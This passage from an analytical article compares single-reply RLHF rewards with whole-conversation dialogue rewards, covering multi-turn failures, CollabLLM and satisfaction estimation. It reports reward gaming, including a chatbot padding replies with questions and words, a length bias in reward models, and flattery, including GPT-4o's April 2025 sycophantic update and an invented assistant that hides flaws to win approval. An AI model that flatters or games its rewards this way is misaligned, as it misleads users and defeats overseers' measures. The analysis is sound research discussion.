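With the penalty, the method worked well. Contractors preferred the replies of the largest finished model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time.

### An episode of one reply

Ouyang and colleagues call their training environment a "bandit environment". The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that pays out after a single pull. The model receives a prompt and writes a reply, and the reward model scores it. The episode then ends, so what the user would have said next has no effect on the reward.

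A dialogue policy trained on the outcome of a call can choose differently. The next table continues the restaurant example with invented results. It uses the common dialogue reward of 20 points for success minus one point per exchange.

| | Name a restaurant | Ask about food first |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer this reply | 60% | 40% |
| Score from the reward model | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Users who end up with a suitable restaurant | 50% | 80% |
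| Exchanges | 1 | 2 |
| Average dialogue reward | 10 − 1 = 9 | 16 − 2 = 14 |

RLHF would favour naming a restaurant, whereas the dialogue reward would favour asking first. If most raters expected the question to lead to a better restaurant, they would choose the question, and the reward model would learn to score such questions higher. But the reward would still reflect what raters expected to happen rather than what happened.

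Raters can judge replies better if they hold the conversation themselves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had people chat with a language model about any task they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. These raters knew what they wanted, but they had to choose before they saw how the conversation would go after either reply.

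In training, Bai and colleagues also cut existing conversations off after a human turn and had the model write only the next reply. The model could therefore learn to respond well to a conversation in progress, but not that asking a question in its first turn would make its third turn better.

Bai and colleagues found a related problem when they tested the trained models. The reward model predicted much larger improvements than people's choices showed. A significant part of the gap arose because, in training, the model added one reply to a conversation that other models had shaped, while in the test, the models being compared wrote every reply. Scores for single replies can therefore be a poor guide to how much people will prefer a model across a whole conversation, though this result doesn't show that training on whole conversations would have closed the gap.

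### What changed form and what disappeared

The table compares standard RLHF, as practised in these papers, with two rewards from dialogue research: the PARADISE formula and the reward that Ultes and colleagues built from the final Interaction Quality score.

| | PARADISE | Interaction Quality | Standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The user | Trained observers | Paid raters, who sometimes hold the conversation |
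| What they judge | The whole conversation | The conversation so far, after each exchange | One reply, given the text before it |
| Kind of judgement | Score | Score | Comparison |
| Separate measure of task success | Yes | No | No |
| Length and repairs as costs | Yes, if they help to predict users' ratings | One point per exchange; repairs count only through the score | No |
| How far ahead the reward looks | End of the conversation | End of the conversation | End of the reply |
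| Readable weights | Yes | Only for length and the final score | No |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. In RLHF, the reward model scores the final reply using the earlier conversation as context. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the reward model predicted people's choices slightly better at the first turn than at later turns, where its accuracy hardly changed as conversations got longer.

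Earlier errors lower an Interaction Quality score, but in RLHF both replies in a comparison follow the same history, so whatever has already annoyed the user affects both equally. Adding the same number to the scores of all replies to a given prompt would not change the reward model's predicted choices. The comparisons therefore teach the model which reply is better at this point, but not whether the conversation is going well. As a result, it can score a bad reply in one conversation above an excellent reply in another.

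The studies also differ in how close the raters were to the user. The contractors who ranked replies for Ouyang and colleagues read other people's prompts and had to guess what the writers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues warn that these guesses may be wrong, a problem that also affects observers of recorded calls. The raters in Bai and colleagues' study did not have to guess, because they were the users, like the laboratory callers who supplied ratings for PARADISE. Unlike those callers, they chose their own tasks, and training did not use a verdict on the whole conversation.

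RLHF dropped task success as a separate part of the reward but kept it in testing. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, contractors recorded whether each reply attempted the right task and whether it obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. They also rated its overall quality from 1 to 7. With these separate ratings, the researchers could tell whether a model had become better at following instructions or merely more pleasant to read, whereas the reward combined these qualities in one number.

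This kind of training can't penalize a conversation for its length, because every episode has exactly one turn. It can't penalize repairs either, because the user corrects a misunderstanding only after the reward has been given. A rater who notices the misunderstanding will choose another reply, but a rater who overlooks it, or sees the same mistake in both replies, will not penalize it.

Length usually counts against a dialogue in PARADISE, but it can count in a reply's favor in RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small edits that improved a summary. When the improved version was shorter, other people preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The reward model was therefore more biased towards long summaries than people were.

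The Communicator researchers could see the effect of long system turns as a weight in their formula and test it by removing that term. A reward model with billions of parameters has no single weight for length, so Stiennon and colleagues had to create test cases to find the length bias, and such tests reveal only the biases that researchers think to look for.

Dialogue researchers had already used learning from comparisons before RLHF. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, estimated a reward from pairs of dialogue sequences. They used annotators' existing ratings to calculate which sequence in each pair was better. Christiano and colleagues cite this work among earlier research on learning from human ratings or rankings. In later RLHF for language models, people made the comparisons themselves, and they compared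 single replies instead of sequences of turns.

Both traditions also try to save human effort. Su and colleagues' restaurant system asked callers for a rating only when its estimator was unsure. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this method worked worse than choosing clips at random.

### A chatbot trained on users' reactions

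Jaques and colleagues came closer to the older approach than later RLHF did. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. They then trained new chatbots on this fixed dataset, calculating rewards from the conversations instead of asking people for judgements.

Most of these rewards were based on the user's next message, including how positive it was, how many words it contained and how often the user typed "ha". Another measured how close the chatbot's reply was in meaning to the user's message. The length of the conversation also counted, but here longer was treated as better. A final reward counted the chatbot's questions.

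Few of these signals described a whole conversation, but the value of a reply in training included the rewards expected later, as in the dialogue systems that learned Q-values. To estimate those rewards, the program added the user's actual response to the conversation and predicted how much reward the chatbot could still receive from its next turn onwards. A question that drew a dull immediate answer could therefore gain value if it tended to lead to a livelier exchange later.

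Ninety people then rated the chatbots on five scales from 1 to 7, including fluency and empathy. Chatbots trained with the drift penalty got total scores of 14.0 to 14.7 out of 35, and those trained without it got 10.6 to 11.9. One chatbot trained without the penalty had learned to ask a question at every turn and to use as many words as it could, even when they made no sense.

The trained chatbots got better reactions from users than the original chatbot, which had no reinforcement learning, but their quality ratings were no higher. The drift penalty had prevented the training from ruining the chatbot, but there was no clear sign that people thought the conversations had improved. Jaques and colleagues accept that their rewards do not fully capture what makes a good conversation.

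Jaques and colleagues also trained chatbots on one reward at a time. The one trained on positive sentiment had the highest total, 15.4, compared with 13.6 for conversation length and 13.0 for users' votes on individual replies. The margins of error were about 1.5 points or more, so the order is uncertain. They attribute the poor result for votes to how rarely users voted, even though users were instructed to.

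### Comparing whole conversations

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) compares whole conversations, but to evaluate chatbots rather than train them. A rater reads two complete conversations side by side and answers a question about the chatbots, such as which one they would prefer to talk to for a long time.

Li and colleagues wanted to avoid the faults of the two most common methods. Raters who compare single replies can't see that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. Raters who score whole conversations can, but some are more generous than others, and the first chatbot they rate affects their scores for the next. Li and colleagues also tested different wordings of their questions. About 87% of raters agreed when asked which of two speakers was interesting if one had to be interesting and the other boring, but only 70% agreed when asked which was more boring to talk to. Each test used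 just one pair of conversations and about 20 raters, so the best wording may differ for other conversations.

Comparisons were often more sensitive than ratings, but not always. Earlier studies had used ratings to measure how engaging chatbots were, and found significant differences in five of nine pairings. A later test compared conversations between people and the same chatbots, and found significant differences in only three of those pairings. When each chatbot talked to itself instead, comparing the conversations showed significant differences in all nine. But one chatbot that had ranked in the middle when it talked to people started producing nonsense when it talked to itself, and came last.

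*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used ACUTE-Eval as its main evaluation, and applied it to chatbots' conversations with themselves to make some design choices. ACUTE-Eval judgements could in principle train a reward model for whole conversations. The raters would still be observers, so they might choose differently from the people who had talked to the chatbots.

### Why did the reward stop after one reply?

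RLHF researchers explain their use of comparisons more clearly than their other choices. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. In their experiments, comparisons also did better than scores for robots, but the results for Atari games were mixed. A program supplied perfectly accurate judgements in those experiments, so they don't test whether people are more consistent when they compare.

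In later studies, asking people to compare two replies clearly didn't remove disagreement. Contractors who compared replies for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so these figures correspond to a κ of about 0.45 and 0.26. The first raters of the Let's Go bus calls had a κ of 0.31 on a five-point scale, or 0.54 with partial credit for close scores, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

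People can compare whole conversations too. Stiennon and colleagues cite ACUTE-Eval to support collecting comparisons instead of ratings, but in that paper Li and colleagues criticized both ratings and comparisons of single replies. The criticism of single-reply comparisons hardly affected Stiennon and colleagues, because a summary has no next turn. It became relevant when others used the same method to train chat assistants.

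Another reason is that open-ended requests have no attribute-value matrix, the table of correct values that PARADISE uses to measure task success. Nobody can list in advance what a good short story or good career advice must contain. RLHF researchers make a similar point without mentioning PARADISE. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate." Ouyang and colleagues note that tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification and question answering, made up only about 18% of customers' use.

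This explains well why RLHF dropped a separate success measure, but not why it dropped ratings of whole conversations. Users can say how satisfied they are even when there is no answer key. Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues collected satisfaction ratings for conversations in which one person mainly listened to another, and used the ratings to learn a reward and a dialogue policy for an automatic listener. Listening is a far less well-defined task than finding a train, but they concluded from tests with people that the approach worked satisfactorily.

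Rating whole conversations may also be too expensive and too noisy. Christiano and colleagues considered a version of this problem for video clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per second of video, so they chose the shortest clips that people could judge efficiently. For conversations, the argument is mostly a later reconstruction. Bai and colleagues' first dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, or about 11,000 conversations at four comparisons each. One rating per conversation would have given them a quarter as many judgements, and comparing the conversations in pairs, using each only once, would have given an eighth as many. Neither kind of judgement would have shown which reply was responsible for the result.

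Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested how well different kinds of judgement distinguish chatbots. They compared one chatbot with three others that they expected to be worse: a version free to give very short replies, a much smaller version, and one without special training on dialogue. The table shows how often raters preferred the chatbot that was expected to be better.

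| Weaker chatbot | Choice between replies at each turn | Comparison of whole conversations | Rating of one whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to give very short replies | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| Much smaller | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| No special training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 71% |

Each method did best once. The first column has an advantage because the researchers left out the first turn and counted which chatbot won more of the remaining turns in each conversation. Counting each choice after the first turn separately lowers the 93% to 82%, still the highest figure in its row. Choices between replies worked best when one chatbot's replies often made little sense in context. Judgements of whole conversations worked better when the chatbots differed in size, which was harder to notice in any single reply.

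In Smith and colleagues' study, comparing two chatbots on one question took an average of 5.7 hours of paid work when people chose between replies and 6.0 hours when they compared whole conversations, so cost was not a major difference. Ratings of single conversations varied the most when the researchers repeated the evaluation. That is a good reason to avoid ratings, but comparisons of whole conversations were about as repeatable as choices between replies.

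Their data also give some evidence that late problems matter more than early ones. Raters judged each reply as they chatted and then rated the whole conversation. Their judgements of later replies tended to be more strongly related to the final rating, which suggests that they gave more weight to what they remembered best. If so, a bus caller would mind three errors at the end of a call more than three at the beginning. But these were paid chats with only six replies from the chatbot, and nobody deliberately varied when the errors occurred. A reward for single replies can't represent such an effect, because it scores each reply before the conversation is over.

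Scoring whole conversations may have seemed unimportant because of how people first used language models. Among the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their reward model, 46% asked the model to generate text and only 8% were chat. When someone asks for a story, the reply is nearly the whole interaction, so scoring it is close to scoring the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues don't give this mix of prompts as a reason for their design. It also can't be the full explanation for scoring single replies, because Bai and colleagues trained on conversations in the same year and still rewarded one reply at a time.

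Bai and colleagues planned to train models over several turns, but this required a second model to write the human side of the conversation. Dialogue researchers already had user simulators, but these usually pursued one simple goal through dialogue acts. A simulator for a general assistant has to write believable messages on almost any subject and respond sensibly to whatever the assistant says. Bai and colleagues suggested training a language model to imitate the human side. Such a model could still differ from real users in the cases that matter most, as the Cambridge simulator did in failed calls.

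## Do language models do better when trained on whole conversations?

Language models do considerably worse when a user explains a request over several turns than when the same information comes in one message. Training that takes later turns into account has reduced this gap, though mostly in tests with simulated users. Training that rewards each reply on its own may have contributed to the gap, but the evidence is indirect. Training for users' approval is also risky, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when it withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered people.

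### One request in several pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests and split them into "shards", with one piece of information in each. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight and supplies the numbers in later turns.

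Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation, such as one that answered the assistant's question. The conversation ended when the assistant got the answer right or the user had no shards left. Nobody told the assistant that the request would come in pieces.

For comparison, the assistant also received each original instruction in one message, and all its shards in one message as a bulleted list. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, on a scale from 0 to 100:

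| Task | Original instruction | All shards at once | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Scores fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations when the shards came one at a time. Models given the bulleted lists kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

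Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and found that the models could often still do the tasks on a good run. Scores near the top of each model's range fell by only about 16%. But the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points, so a user who has the conversation once can't predict how well it will go.

Translation was an exception. Two models translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, probably because they could translate each part without the others.

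In the conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of ordinary conversations. They think losses would be even larger with real users, because people give up, misunderstand things or never supply a missing detail. They may be right, but real users can also point out mistakes, whereas the simulated user only revealed the next shard.

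### Do newer models still have the problem?

Newer models have improved only a little. Laban's team retested the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the same tasks. The size of the drop depended on both the task and the model, and the models that did best with a complete instruction were not necessarily the most robust in conversation.

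Voice systems also vary greatly in how much accuracy they lose when requests come in pieces instead of all at once. *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for systems that listen and speak, found that GPT-4o Realtime lost 5 percentage points and its smaller version lost about 25. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest accuracy on complete requests, fell from 85% to 55%. A company that tested telephone assistants only on complete requests could easily pick the wrong one.

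Part of the loss may come from the wording. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer. Some lost much of their accuracy when the researchers reworded the question into separate clues, even with all the clues in one message. For such systems, comparing the original question with the conversation would exaggerate the effect of having several turns.

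Tests based on real questions avoid the artificial shards but make it harder to tell why scores fall. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their first ones, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the conversation.

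### What goes wrong in the earlier turns

A model that answers before it has all the details has to guess some of them. In the code and arithmetic tasks, Laban and colleagues found an average score of 30.9 when the model first offered a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answers also grew longer as a conversation went on, apparently because models built on their earlier attempts instead of dropping wrong guesses. The timing result is only a correlation, and models may answer early on the requests that are easy to misread.

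In another test, the user repeated all the shards in one final message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 90.9 when the same list was the only message. The model received the complete request in one message both times, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

Li and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier replies affect its final one. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by only 2.7 points out of 100. On a smaller set, padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made no difference, so the gain did not come from shortening the text.

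The average effect may be small because larger effects in both directions cancel out, since deleting a reply also deletes anything useful in it. Li and colleagues therefore took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates how often a single reply caused the bad result. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and started from poor results, so random variation between runs would mostly look like improvement.

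### Is training on single replies to blame?

We would expect models rewarded for single replies to answer prematurely, because a rater who compares a finished answer with a question may well prefer the answer, as in the invented restaurant example. Laban and colleagues also cite an analysis of chat logs in which people were 15 times as likely as language models to ask a follow-up question.

Laban and colleagues compared finished models rather than ways of training them, so their evidence is indirect, as is the evidence from others. The committee that gave their paper an award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, pointed out that most training data consists of plain text or single turns, while people use the models over many turns (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). A model trained on such data could answer too early even without RLHF,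 if it imitates texts in which a complete answer follows a question.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can do these tasks but misjudge what the user intends. This fits the high scores on good runs. The reward could still be to blame, since a model rewarded for immediate answers would probably not learn to find out what the user meant.

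A proper test would train the same model twice using the same measures of quality, applied once to the reply alone and once to what follows it. Part of the CollabLLM work comes close to this.

### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by what follows

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to play the user during training, as Bai and colleagues had planned to do. The assistant writes several possible replies to the same message. For each reply, the program simulates three continuations of up to two further turns and averages the scores of the resulting conversations. The assistant then learns to prefer the replies with higher averages.

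Each conversation gets this score:

Reward = task success − length penalty + interactivity

For a maths problem, task success is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The length penalty is 0.0005 per token (a word or part of a word), up to 1. Interactivity covers how well the assistant engages with the user and finds out what they need, and another language model rates it from 0 to 1.

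Suppose again that someone wants a restaurant for tonight. The success rates below come from the earlier example, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Name a restaurant | Ask about food first |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Length penalty | 200 tokens: 0.10 | 300 tokens: 0.15 |
| Interactivity | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reward | 0.70 | 1.45 |

Asking first scores higher, as it did under the old dialogue reward, but 0.50 of its lead comes from interactivity and only 0.30 from success. An assistant that asks all relevant questions gets the top mark under the instructions for rating interactivity, so asking questions raises the reward directly as well as through better results.

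This formula resembles PARADISE, which also adds up success and subtracts costs, but Wu and colleagues don't cite PARADISE or Interaction Quality. They also set the weights themselves, whereas PARADISE would have estimated them from users' ratings. They chose a weight of 0.0005 per token, which makes a correct answer worth 2,000 tokens.

#### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, and compared it with the untrained version and with one instructed to ask clarifying questions. The table gives results for the version of CollabLLM that kept learning from new simulated conversations.

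| | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share of tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, average of the three tasks | 37 | 47 | 68 |

The paper reports an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the better baseline. This figure is the average of three relative gains, which are two to four points in absolute terms. In maths, correct answers rose from 25 to 33 out of 200 (16.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. Interactivity rose far more, but it was also part of the reward, so the rise mainly shows that the training worked as intended. Ultes and colleagues had the same problem when they trained and tested dialogue policies with the same estimator of Interaction Quality.

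The simulated user was also instructed to be vague at first and to leave out details, which made clarifying questions unusually valuable. When users say what they want straight away, such questions help less and can waste their time.

A test with questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous, showed some sign of this drawback. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the untrained model.

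In the most relevant experiment, Wu and colleagues trained some models for the document task on success, length and interactivity measured right after the reply, and others on the same measures taken after one, two or three simulated turns. The models trained on the later measurements did better on all three measures. In one coding example, the user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One reply supplied a program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested, and another asked what the user needed. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the program higher, but the reward calculated over two simulated turns was much higher for the question.

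This is the best evidence in these studies that limiting the horizon to one reply does harm, because only the horizon changed and the measures stayed the same. But it covers only one task and one small model, and the user was simulated by a program.

#### Results with people

In a separate study, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. They had to exchange at least eight turns, and they rated the conversation every three turns and again at the end. Everyone received the same payment, so they had little to lose by writing a poor document.

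| | Untrained | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document "good" or better | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document "very good" | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

Wu and colleagues report a 17.6% rise in user satisfaction, which matches the difference in "very good" ratings for the document. With about 60 people per assistant, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty. The difference in engagement is somewhat less likely to be due to chance. People finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6% faster than with the one told to ask questions, which some found repetitive.

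Ratings of the untrained model fell between turns 6 and 9, while those of the other two rose. A single rating of an early reply would not have shown this. The earlier restaurant experiment also used running ratings, but here people had chosen their own topics and could steer the conversation.

The study with people did not include a model trained on the same measures without simulating later turns. We therefore know that users preferred CollabLLM to a model without its training, but not how much of the improvement came from the simulation. Even a reward for single replies might have helped if it had scored good questions highly.

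### Other ways to train on conversations

A developer can ask which of two complete conversations is better, as ACUTE-Eval does, instead of calculating a score. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used such comparisons as the training signal. They argue that only a full conversation shows whether the user's objective was reached, and that judging each turn separately would reward short-sighted choices.

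Wu and colleagues object that such methods learn which replies tend to occur in successful conversations rather than which replies cause the success. This is a problem if the conversations come from an old log, but less of one if the model generates both conversations itself, because it can then try different replies in similar situations, as NJFun did. Training this way still takes many comparisons, because one verdict covers every reply in the conversation.

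Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, reduced the loss without rewarding the outcome of a conversation at all. Their method has two stages:

1. The model imitates conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details, then answers once it has everything.
2. The model goes through a new conversation and writes every reply except the last. The original model, given all the shards in one message, serves as the teacher and writes the final answer. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives to the words of that answer towards the teacher's.

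On arithmetic problems, this training closed 75 to 100% of the gap in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The trained models reached 92 to 100% of the original single-message score and used up to a third fewer tokens. They had few new facts to learn, since each model's teacher was the same model given the request in a more convenient layout.

So the loss can largely disappear without a satisfaction score or a reward for the whole conversation, at least on problems with a single right answer. But the test suits models that wait, because the simulated user always has another shard to give until the request is complete. A real user who has said everything may not know what the assistant is waiting for. Chen and colleagues found that models hesitated too much after the first stage, and the second stage was partly meant to correct this. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via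 Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning for a similar purpose, rewarding models for correct answers and for holding back when an answer isn't yet possible.

### Estimating satisfaction from a chat

Open-ended conversations may have no right answer to check, so researchers have also used language models to estimate whether the user was satisfied. In SPUR, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model works from a list of signs of satisfaction and a list of signs of dissatisfaction. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind. The model checks the conversation against both lists, records which items match, and gives a verdict, its confidence and a one-sentence reason.

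Like the weights in PARADISE, the lists let a developer see what a score is based on. The lists can also account for what a user writes, while the older formulas relied mostly on counts from a log.

Judging a whole conversation is a different task from judging each utterance in it. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) compared several methods on ratings of single utterances. SPUR did relatively poorly, as did GPT-4, even when given three examples. The best method, PRAISE, uses signs such as the user saying "thank you", asking for more information or declining an offer. The paper suggests that SPUR did badly because it was built for entire sessions. Higashinaka and colleagues had a similar difficulty in 2010, when they tried to infer ratings of single utterances from overall ratings.

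A "thank you" is also weaker evidence of satisfaction than it seems. Su and colleagues suspected that some callers were too polite to report a failure, and such callers presumably thank the system even when it fails. If a model is rewarded for estimated satisfaction, it can learn to get users to thank it without satisfying them. Jaques and colleagues' chatbots similarly got better reactions from users but no better ratings.

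### When users' approval became a reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It also thinks the thumbs data probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no comparison with and without the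 thumbs data, so the size of their effect is unknown.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

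The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that had been used as a reward in training. If people like flattery, training a model on their approval makes it flatter them more, and this looks like an improvement when the model is tested on their approval. Adding more users to the trial would have increased confidence in the wrong result without correcting the bias.

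This would be a problem even if ratings measured satisfaction perfectly. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to check a plan, and 30 of the plans have a serious flaw. An honest assistant points out all 30 flaws, and ten of those users are annoyed enough to give a thumbs-down. A flattering assistant praises every plan and pleases everyone, so it scores higher on satisfaction even though it points out none of the flaws.

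| | Honest assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 90 | 100 |
| Users with a correct assessment of their plan | 100 | 70 |

Every rating here is sincere, and each user knows best how satisfied they are, but users don't know what the assistant failed to tell them. Observers who judged only how pleased the user seemed would have the same problem. Asking users at the end of the conversation wouldn't help either, unless they had discovered the flaw by then.

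Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to single replies, so the episode doesn't show how a rating of the whole conversation would have worked. Such a rating might have caught some failures, for example when a program the assistant had praised crashed a few turns later. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI still noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ignoring complaints would make ordinary failures harder to find.

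### Would a separate measure of success have helped?

Dialogue researchers usually recorded task success as well as satisfaction, so they could see that NJFun's learned policy completed more tasks but got no better ratings. A table like the one above would also have shown that the flattering assistant's ratings didn't match its task success.

The PARADISE formula would not have done so, because it takes its weights from users' satisfaction. In the invented example, all 30 users who got a wrong assessment were satisfied, compared with 160 of the 170 who got a correct one. If success were the only predictor, its weight would be negative, and a system trained on the formula would get a higher reward for missing the flaws. Success offers protection only if it is reported as a separate result or set as a minimum that even a more popular model must meet.

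OpenAI already measured some kinds of success separately. Its evaluations covered subjects such as maths and coding, where a program can often check the answer, and the results had generally looked good. These evaluations would not have shown how ChatGPT responded when someone described a quarrel and asked whether they were right to be angry. OpenAI says it had not fully recognized how many people now used ChatGPT for personal advice. Nobody can fill in an attribute-value matrix for such conversations beforehand.

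The expert testers came closest to noticing the fault. Like the raters of Interaction Quality, they were trained and had a written standard, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages flattery. Although they talked to the model themselves, they were judging its behaviour and had no personal stake in being told they were right. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before releasing a model and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when users' ratings are good.
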